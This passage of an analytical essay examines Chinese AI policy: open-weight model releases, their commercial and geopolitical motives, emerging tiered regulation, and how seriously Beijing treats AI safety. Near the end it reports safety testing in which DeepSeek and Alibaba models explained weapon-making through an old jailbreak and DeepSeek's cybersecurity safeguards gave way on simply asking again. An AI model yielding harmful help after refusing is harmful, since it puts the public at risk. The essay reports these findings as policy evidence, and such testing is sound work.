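Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a blog post in September that spread widely in China. He fears that a few companies will control the best AI and everyone else will have only weak versions. He wants frontier AI to be open and cheap, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide that (Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu also expects AI to match his specialist skills within a year, but he keeps working on it because he thinks other companies would build the same systems anyway.

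Companies have more practical reasons to publish weights. Webster notes that Chinese start-ups lack the chips to serve many users while training the next model. Customers who run the model on their own computers supply the computing power. Open release also attracts investors and talented staff. But a developer can't easily charge for a model that anyone can download. Moonshot's technicians told a visitor in May that their research team favoured openness while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models (The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*).

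The Chinese government gains influence abroad through open models. According to Trivium China, roughly 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Chinese models. Some of these are national projects in other countries. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which received government funding and was Japan's largest model at its launch in March 2026, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model is based on Alibaba's Qwen.

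These benefits come with the risk that users will remove the safeguards from copies that nobody can recall. Supporters reply that outsiders can inspect the models and use them for defense. Inspection helps less than with ordinary software, because nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code, but outsiders can at least run their own experiments. Defensive use, as in Hugging Face's analysis of the July break-in, is a stronger argument, although attackers can download the same model.

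The cost of hardware complicates both sides' arguments. Webster writes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity. This keeps many small criminals from using them, but not rich gangs or hostile states. It also means that publishing the weights does not give everyone the equal access Liu hopes for.

In his speech at the 2026 conference, Xi endorsed "open source and openness" but also called for security and controllability. Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two, though many foreign readers took the endorsement as the government's final word. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* traces the openness slogan to China's 2017 AI plan, where it seems to have referred broadly to sharing technology.

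Other parts of the government have begun to add conditions to open-source sharing. China's planning agency has linked it to compliance systems, and a standards body is drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says China may regulate these models by level of risk. China could then keep most releases open and restrict only the most dangerous models, but regulators would need reliable tests to identify them.

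Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to stop developers from releasing open-weight models. The state already identifies and monitors people online, and developers build some political controls into the weights. He thinks a cyber threat to China itself is a more likely trigger. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium also thinks a major security incident could change the policy. Judging by China's handling of COVID-19, she expects Beijing would end open releases without disclosing what had happened. Waiting for an incident is a poor way to manage open weights, because officials could then block only future releases.

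### Does China take AI safety seriously?

MIRI's collection makes a reasonable case that Chinese leaders are willing to talk about extreme risks. It includes statements by Xi and two other members of the Politburo's Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ mainly in how they frame and rank them. Schaefer thinks China's dismissive reply to Amodei hides how much regulation Beijing is already planning.

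These are mostly statements rather than actions, and many were made for foreign audiences. None of the officials MIRI quotes endorses the halt it wants, though MIRI has good reason to look for partners. Chan's view is closer to the evidence. He finds that Chinese policymakers worry more about political content, psychological dependence on chatbots and social unrest than about cyberattacks and runaway systems, though he sees "limited signs" of growing concern about the last two.

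Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security is much more critical. In *Red Lines* (2026), he calls Chinese AI governance "an instrument of political control" and says it is not about safety in the Western sense. He cites the rules on socialist values and the listing of "challenges to existing social order" as a risk in version 2.0 of TC260's framework. But the same version also made preventing loss of control one of its principles, which an expert explanation on the CAC's website linked to threats to human survival. Remler's description is fairly accurate for the binding rules but doesn't fit everything Chinese regulators write.

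According to Kanchwala, the Chinese government confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law. A mandatory standard for AI agents is also in preparation. Until the texts exist, nobody can tell whether either will set binding requirements for developers on loss of control or mostly extend existing controls on content.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the case for China. In December 2025, testers at the China Media Project got DeepSeek and Alibaba models to explain how to make several kinds of weapon, using a trick that OpenAI had long since blocked (Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*). In July 2026, ASPI reported a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that people could get past DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards simply by asking again. Chinese regulators enforce refusals on political topics before a chatbot reaches the public,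 so they could presumably demand stronger refusals on weapons too. There appears to be no public case in which they stopped a release over loss-of-control risk.

Different people worry about frontier risk in the United States and China, so comparing the countries as wholes can be misleading. In the United States, the heads of leading AI laboratories have asked for a slowdown and the president has refused. In China, the president warns of loss of control, while Chan finds no company founders who describe superhuman AI as a threat to humanity.

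The lack of public alarm in China is weak evidence of what people think. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that the debate is quiet because of "control, not consent". As a small example, Liu cut short a passage about AI and communism in his post, saying it might not get past the censors if he went on.
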